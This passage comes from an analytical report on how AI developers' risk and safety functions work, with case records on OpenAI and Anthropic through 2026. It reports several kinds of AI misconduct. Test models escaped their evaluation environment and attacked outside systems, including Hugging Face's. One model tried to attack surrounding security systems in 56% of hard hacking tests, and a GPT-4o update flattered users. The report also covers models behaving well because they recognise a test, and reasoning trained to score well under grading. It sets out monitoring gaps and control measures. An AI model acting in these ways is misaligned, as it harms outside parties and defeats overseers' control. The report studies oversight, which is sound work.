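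Ellul and Yerramilli's figures also complicate the claim about pay. When they separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits mainly with a better-paid officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure was significantly related to tail risk, although the full index was. High pay may therefore be mostly a sign that a bank takes risk seriously. If so, raising a risk lead's salary without changing anything else would do little to reduce risk.

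It is similarly hard to tell whether reporting lines matter. The Dodd-Frank rules required the risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee. If access to the board were enough, the officers whom banks had to appoint should have had some effect. But the researchers couldn't check whom the officers actually reported to, and a bank that appointed one unwillingly could have kept the meetings short.

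Authority seems more likely than not to help, because an officer whom everybody can ignore seems unlikely to change anything. The statistics give this some support, but they don't show how much a company would gain by moving an existing risk lead up the hierarchy.

### From banks to AI developers

Schuett doubts that AI companies could learn very much from findings in other industries, even if the findings were better. AI companies concentrate on research, their technology has an unusually wide range of uses and therefore of risks, and he thinks the effect of any structure depends mainly on how a company sets it up. These doubts are reasonable but apply more to some findings than to others.

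The largest difference is how often things go wrong. A bank's share price moves every trading day, so each bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's study had about a dozen bad days a year. A bank's risk officer can compare her forecasts with what happened, and the chief executive can see whether her warnings were sound. A risk lead at an AI company who warns that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon gets no such feedback. If nothing happens, she may have been wrong, her safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

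This also limits what statistics about AI developers could show. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a good risk function would halve it. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 30% without risk functions and 55% with them. So either ten years without a catastrophe or a single catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whether the risk functions had worked.

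For severe AI risks, the crisis of 2007–2008 may be a better guide than ordinary years at a bank, because it was rare and severe and came from securities that many banks had misjudged. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the large effects they found during the crisis to normal times. They also found that shares in banks with strong risk functions earned higher returns during the crisis but not in other years. An AI developer's investors may likewise see no reason to pay for a strong risk function until something has gone badly wrong.

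Who suffers the harm also matters. In the bank studies, the banks' own shareholders bore the losses, which gives a chief executive some reason to listen to the risk officer. Most victims of a dangerous AI model would be outsiders. Equal employment is closer to AI because the people who lose most from unfair promotion don't decide who gets promoted. Making someone responsible for equal employment did seem to help, but employers had to report the results to the government every year. No regulator collects a comparable yearly count of the harm done by AI developers' models.

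Banks also have supervisors who can examine their records and order changes. A risk officer can tell a reluctant chief executive that the supervisor will object, and few risk leads at AI developers have had that support. But a bank may appoint a risk officer only to please its supervisor, and a developer that appoints one without pressure may be more likely to take the role seriously. Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated mortgage lenders made worse loans, so supervision doesn't guarantee good decisions.

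The Dodd-Frank result will become more relevant to AI as rules start to call for developers to name the people responsible for risk, as the EU's code of practice does. The developers that have to change most will be those that saw least need for a risk lead. If they behave like the banks, they will fill the posts without reducing risk. A regulator could ask for evidence of what the risk lead has done, such as releases they delayed and objections that management overruled.

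What happened with derivatives may also happen with AI. Safety frameworks set thresholds, and a risk lead can see the job as keeping the company well away from them or as helping it get as close as the framework allows. A risk lead who took the second view would be popular with product teams and might hold a high rank, so her standing in the company would be a misleading sign of safety.

The comparison with other industries is fairly close for the more ordinary harms of AI, such as privacy leaks or hiring tools that treat applicants unfairly. These harms happen often enough to count, so a company can see whether they become rarer after it puts somebody in charge. The results from the certified workplaces suggest that a well-run system could reduce them noticeably, though nobody has yet measured whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 reduces them.

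## Case record: OpenAI's Preparedness function, 2023 to 2026

A single company's history can sometimes show how it reached a particular decision, which statistics about many companies can't. OpenAI has had a team for catastrophic risks since 2023 and has reorganised it repeatedly. In 2026 the company paused or delayed some of its most valuable work for safety reasons. It has explained why but has seldom named who decided, so it is hard to tell how much the team contributed to these decisions.

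### Three heads and a long vacancy

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023. The original plan, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was for the team to examine the limits of what the company's most capable models could do, run evaluations and write up the results.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of Preparedness. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change, days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quotes a former senior employee who thought Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but the bank studies suggest that a risk lead's authority may matter more than their title.

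Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. He helped prepare the second version of the Preparedness Framework, but stepped down in about March 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had also reorganised its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, now handled all governance under its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, and several other teams shared the rest of the preparedness work. OpenAI had therefore spread this work across teams more than a year before the press reported that it had disbanded the Preparedness team.

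OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025, about nine months after Quiñonero Candela left. The pay was $555,000 plus equity, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. Rogelberg names Mądry as the previous head and omits Quiñonero Candela, which is understandable because OpenAI had not publicly announced either man's departure from the post.

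In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Scandinaro led the Preparedness team for around five months before moving to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

Between December 2023 and July 2026, Mądry headed Preparedness for about seven months, Quiñonero Candela for eight and Scandinaro for five. The post was empty for the other ten or eleven months, about a third of the period, unless OpenAI filled it without saying so.

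Other people did the work in the meantime. In April 2025 OpenAI's spokesperson described Agarwal as making all the decisions about which safeguards were needed, based on the evaluations. But short tenures are still a problem, because a risk lead who accepts a safeguard in March and leaves in July may never learn whether it was good enough. Her successor also has to find out what the company has promised before objecting to anything. That may take a while at OpenAI. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

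### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, a few weeks after Quiñonero Candela left, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It soon regretted the release because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash.

OpenAI published its own account the following week. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who trialled the new version liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. The company released the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and admitted that the release had been the wrong decision.

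The testers noticed the problem and their warning reached the decision-makers, but it didn't change the decision. This is the weak point in the earlier four-step calculation. The testers had only an impression, while the people who wanted to release the update had favourable numbers. OpenAI sensibly changed its rules, but only after a public embarrassment. Under the new rules, problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the numbers looked good.

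A stronger Head of Preparedness might not have helped, because the Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and a flattering chatbot fell outside it. But flattery can be dangerous too. Rogelberg reports that by the end of 2025 OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions, though he doesn't connect these suits to the April update.

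### Two delays at the board committee's request

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety structure has changed release dates is Zico Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial. Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

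Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. Kolter had some interest in making his committee look effective, but he was testifying in court, and whether the committee formally requested a delay is a fairly clear matter of fact. He didn't say which models the committee held back, for how long, or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented harm.

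The board committee, rather than the Head of Preparedness, made these decisions. This matches the bank study, in which lower risk was more strongly associated with a better board committee than with a well-paid risk officer. OpenAI's committee has also become more independent of management. Altman was one of its original members but had left by September 2024, when Kolter became chair.

The committee also has weaknesses. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff to help oversee the company. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to appoint a second such director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring.

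OpenAI has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led research on aligning language models at the company until 2021, so he should be able to judge technical evidence that many directors would have to take on trust, though only if that evidence reaches the board.

### Safety under a research executive

OpenAI has broken up several other safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and both of the team's leaders left. Miles Brundage, the company's adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned that October, and the company moved his team into other departments. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

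A larger change followed in July. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain would run safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives these details from a report in Wired.

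Chen explained in the memo that the company was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter post. Faster releases are a good reason to bring safety staff closer to researchers, since a slow check will come too late, but an equally good reason to want someone independent who can slow releases down.

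Glaese had been head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, so was already familiar with safety work. But the new post combines responsibility for research with responsibility for judging its risks, two responsibilities that the three lines model gives to different people. The EU's code of practice also calls for a separate executive to monitor risk management, so somebody else at OpenAI would have to do that job.

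Achiam left a few days before the news about Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports two more departures. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Departures like these are weak evidence about how a company treats risk, because people leave for many reasons. OpenAI was also losing senior people from its commercial side, and The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left by mid-August. Still, the departures meant that several of the people most likely to remember why OpenAI had accepted a particular risk in 2025 were no longer there.

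### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target that company. The details most useful for studying OpenAI's risk function are what its staff noticed and how they responded.

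Staff had some warning. On 27 June, people responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain, quoting material that OpenAI released. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed, and on 7 July it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which by then had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

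OpenAI's risk function failed at noticing the problem as well as at deciding what to do about it. An outside company suffered the attack and made it public before OpenAI understood what had happened. The June decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, but large companies see a lot of odd activity on their networks, and most of it is harmless.

One reason is that OpenAI wasn't monitoring these evaluations closely. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had concentrated its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous. The incident happened during a test meant to measure danger, and apparently few people had considered the test itself dangerous.

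OpenAI responded by pausing its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The company hasn't said who ordered these steps. It has assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

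### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report.

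The two accounts agree on most of the facts. In both, different specialists are in charge of different risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a new Head of Preparedness, although Scandinaro had moved to other work. That may matter more than the group's name, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

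Critics can reasonably argue that the change weakens independent judgement. A separate team can compare the evidence on all the risks and is clearly responsible if it misses something. When the work is divided, the cyber and biology specialists may each find a worrying result just short of a threshold, without anyone considering the two results together. Embedded specialists may also come to see risk as their colleagues do.

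The opposite argument is that specialists do better analysis when they are close to the work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web, although critical, also argues that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason.

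OpenAI's arrangement is close to the mixed one that looked best in theory, because the specialists report to a head of safety rather than a product manager. If a cyber specialist disagrees with the researchers, she can take the matter to Jain. But Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both safety and research, and Glaese reports to Chen, who runs research. The specialists' reporting line is therefore independent of research for only one step. Above Jain, they depend on the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. The chief executive or a designate appoints the advisory group's members.

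Much therefore depends on Jain, and on whether Glaese listens when safety and research conflict. Neither the organisation chart nor OpenAI's denial shows whether that will happen. The reported change came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which looks bad, but the company had been moving in this direction since 2025.

### Astra and the August pause

About a week later, OpenAI had to make the kind of judgement it had created the Preparedness team to make. Astra, a model it was developing, had done unusually well in tests of coding and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

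The company paused all work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. In its announcement, the company said internal evaluations and expert assessments had alerted it to the risk, but it didn't name who made the decision.

This is the best example in OpenAI's history of a written threshold affecting a decision. OpenAI set a Critical level for cybersecurity in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, long before anyone knew which model would reach it first. It acted on a suspicion, before it had proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The finding came soon after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, so the reorganisation hadn't stopped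 the process from working. But many of the same people were presumably still running the same tests, and the effects of a reorganisation may take longer to appear.

The Hugging Face incident makes the threshold's effect harder to isolate. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had attacked another company, so continuing as before with a model that was better at hacking would have been reckless even without the framework.

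On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons. In September it described the two-week pause as following the incident, so the incident was probably the more important cause.

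OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much the work cost. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That is a substantial continuing expense, and probably a better sign of commitment than another policy document.

The company also changed who is supposed to stop a dangerous run. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, the responders apparently let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

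OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and on 1 September confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In an internal test based on 20 recently disclosed security flaws, Astra had found and used two more that were previously unknown. The company nevertheless judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, and has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

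Part of OpenAI's case was a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI trained the model, designed the test and judged the result, and it had strong reasons to want to release Astra. A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

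Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI was pausing some work but not stopping. Even so, OpenAI delayed valuable work at considerable expense, which a purely ceremonial risk function could not have achieved.

### A second pause in September

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two more layers of protection. These details come from OpenAI's own reports, as summarised in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

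In July, OpenAI learned what its models had done after another company disclosed the attack. In September, its own system raised the alarm in 15 minutes. OpenAI had clearly become better at detecting incidents, because the July attack had led it to extend its monitoring.

The delay before staff stopped the work is less reassuring. Under the August rule, they should have paused it if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within half an hour. The alert may not have been in the most serious category, or staff may have had technical trouble stopping the run. If neither is true, they missed their own deadline by about two hours.

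In November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The order takes effect in the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each of their programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. Control Room should help a great deal if most of the delay in September was technical, but it would have saved very little time if staff spent the delay deciding whether to stop.

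OpenAI also wants to settle more questions before training starts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal and concedes that they will be hard to apply to AI because each new level of ability brings surprises.

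A safety case could shift the burden of proof, much as a required signature does. In the GPT-4o decision, that burden fell on the testers who had doubts. But a safety case helps only if someone with the authority to block a release reads it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions the group has to see. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group makes the final decision.

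Despite these measures, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

### Who raised the risk, and who decided

The table compares the main decisions. "Not named" means that OpenAI has described the decision as the company's without saying who made it.

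| Decision | Who or what raised the risk | Who decided | Known cost | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Not named | Withdrawal within days | Good test results, despite the doubts |
| Delay two models, dates unknown | Board committee | Board committee made the requests | Unknown | Written process |
| Restrict research runs, July 2026 | Hugging Face, after staff misjudged earlier signs | Not named | Many research runs stopped | Incident |
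| Restrict work on Astra, August 2026 | Internal evaluations and experts | Not named | Delays to development and release | Written threshold |
| Pause reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | The incident and the Astra results | Not named | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Mostly the incident |
| Pause training and evaluation, September 2026 | Monitoring system | Not named | Work stopped until 1 October | Incident |

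Incidents led to most of the expensive decisions. The written process mattered in at least two cases and may have mattered in others that nobody has disclosed. The table is probably biased towards incidents, because the public hears about those but not about a release that OpenAI quietly postpones.

The two causes also reinforced each other. OpenAI might have met the requirements for a Critical model with less effort if the incident had not happened, and without the threshold it might have treated the incident as an ordinary security failure and continued with Astra.

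Nobody has publicly credited a Head of Preparedness with any of these decisions. Scandinaro held the post during the June warnings, but it isn't clear whether anyone passed them on. The framework gives the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive or a designate, so one of them may have approved the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI has published a lot about its safety process but has disclosed little about how particular people used it.

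### Outside assessors on site

In September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise, and the public was still worried about the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators who can see internal records might be able to answer some of these questions.

That month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments under such a scheme be continuous, and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The assessments should cover how a developer monitors its AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. A day later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before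 publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four assessors, all of them working on a pilot basis:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
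- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither pilot is continuous in GovAI's sense. Major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so four months covers about one release cycle.

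The assessors also have much less access than employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem free to talk to staff, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

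That last rule could defeat one of the main purposes of having outsiders in the building. An engineer who thought managers had ignored a warning would have to tell the company that she wanted to talk about it. The internal auditors Schuett proposes would at least hear her in confidence. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

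The four arrangements differ in independence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but finds it falls short of what Altman promised.

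Apollo negotiated some useful protections for its two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm them, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or OpenAI kept it from finding out.

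## Case records: Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has seldom named the people who made its safety decisions, but Anthropic identifies them by title. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. This makes Anthropic the most promising place to look for a risk lead who changes decisions, although, like OpenAI, it usually reports only what "we" decided.

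The other three companies' records are less favourable than Anthropic's. xAI's published framework didn't cover the things that went wrong, Microsoft tested a model without asking its safety board, and Google removed the two leaders of its AI ethics team.

### Anthropic's officer and the stricter safeguards

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the officer's post. Sam McCandlish had it first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. A co-founder is harder to ignore or dismiss than a manager hired from outside, but a chief science officer has a stake in the research he is supposed to check. By Schuett's test, any officer who approves releases belongs in the first line.

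In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards known as ASL-3, which include stronger protection for the model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out. The decision changed the terms of the release but didn't stop it. Kaplan, the company's risk lead, told Time that it leaned towards caution when it was unsure. Risk leads rarely explain decisions about particular models in public.

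Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the weights. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get around a released model's safeguards than to steal the model, so a few employees who might steal it made little difference.

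That is a sensible argument, but the company made it about a week before it first had to meet the standard. The officer who approves releases also helps propose changes to the policy. The board has to approve those changes, so it should be the one to ask why a rule is being relaxed just before a launch.

### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about how Anthropic's policy works in practice comes from failures the company reported itself. Those from the policy's first year were mostly late or incomplete tests. The ones it reported in August 2026, in its second Risk Report under version 3 of the policy, were more serious.

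*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. After learning of the gap, the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

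Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several other failures. AI agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which is risky because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well rather than reveals what it is doing.

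A veto would have been little use in most of these cases. The filters had a gap for eleven months that nobody knew about, so there was no decision to veto, and the people approving new models during that time were relying on a safeguard that was partly missing. The company needed somebody to check that its safeguards still worked, which is closer to an internal auditor's job than to an approving officer's.

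On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude internet access.

Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. In August, staff discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January, only because they were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many, and found no other case as serious. Preparing for METR's review therefore improved Anthropic's record of incidents before METR had read the transcripts. A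 developer with no outside reviewer to prepare for might have missed the fourth incident.

Anthropic handled the explanation less well than the search. It argued in a letter to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

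### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it lacked adequate safeguards, as GovAI explains. Version 3, from February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

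Many critics thought the whole point of the old policy was to bind Anthropic in advance. Some say Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them it was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. Nathan Calvin of Encode included the policy change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected that the company had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei replied that both documents needed flexibility.

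Version 3 still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every such rival has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The first condition will seldom apply. Amodei writes that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second requires Anthropic to know a lot about the security of companies that have strong reasons to keep it secret.

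The new policy is stricter in one respect. If the argument that rivals are just as dangerous plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead, the chief executive and the officer can no longer approve it alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers. These powers belong to people who don't run the research. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument about rivals plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can decide whether the extra check applies.

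Version 3 also relies on public goals, and Anthropic has met at least one of them early. By 1 January 2027, it aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test. It is still evidence that the company planned and finished safety work, even without a commitment to pause.

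### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of two Risk Reports, both of which the chief executive and the officer had to approve. It agreed that the risks were low but repeatedly found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

METR (2026) published the first review in May. It covered the risk that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had called this risk very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The two approvers had therefore signed off on a correct conclusion that the report did not support well.

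Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar conclusion about the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence implied.

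Limited capabilities are an uncomfortable reason for low risk, because Anthropic is working hard to increase them. Risk that is low for this reason is weak evidence that the company's risk function works, and a poor guide to future risk.

The October review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but the company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

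In November METR published a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had supplied extensive internal data. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that the August report had understated this acceleration. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

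Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. That worry is legitimate on this subject, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

The threshold is rather demanding. Anthropic has to observe or expect AI progress at double its former rate, or two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automated research. In the company's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

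On 10 November, five days after METR's papers appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and its lawyers were telling it to disclose anything important.

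### The training delay of November 2026

The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February would have required stronger safeguards if research accelerated dramatically, and a pause if the company didn't have them. Version 3 allowed the company to continue, but three weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model anyway.

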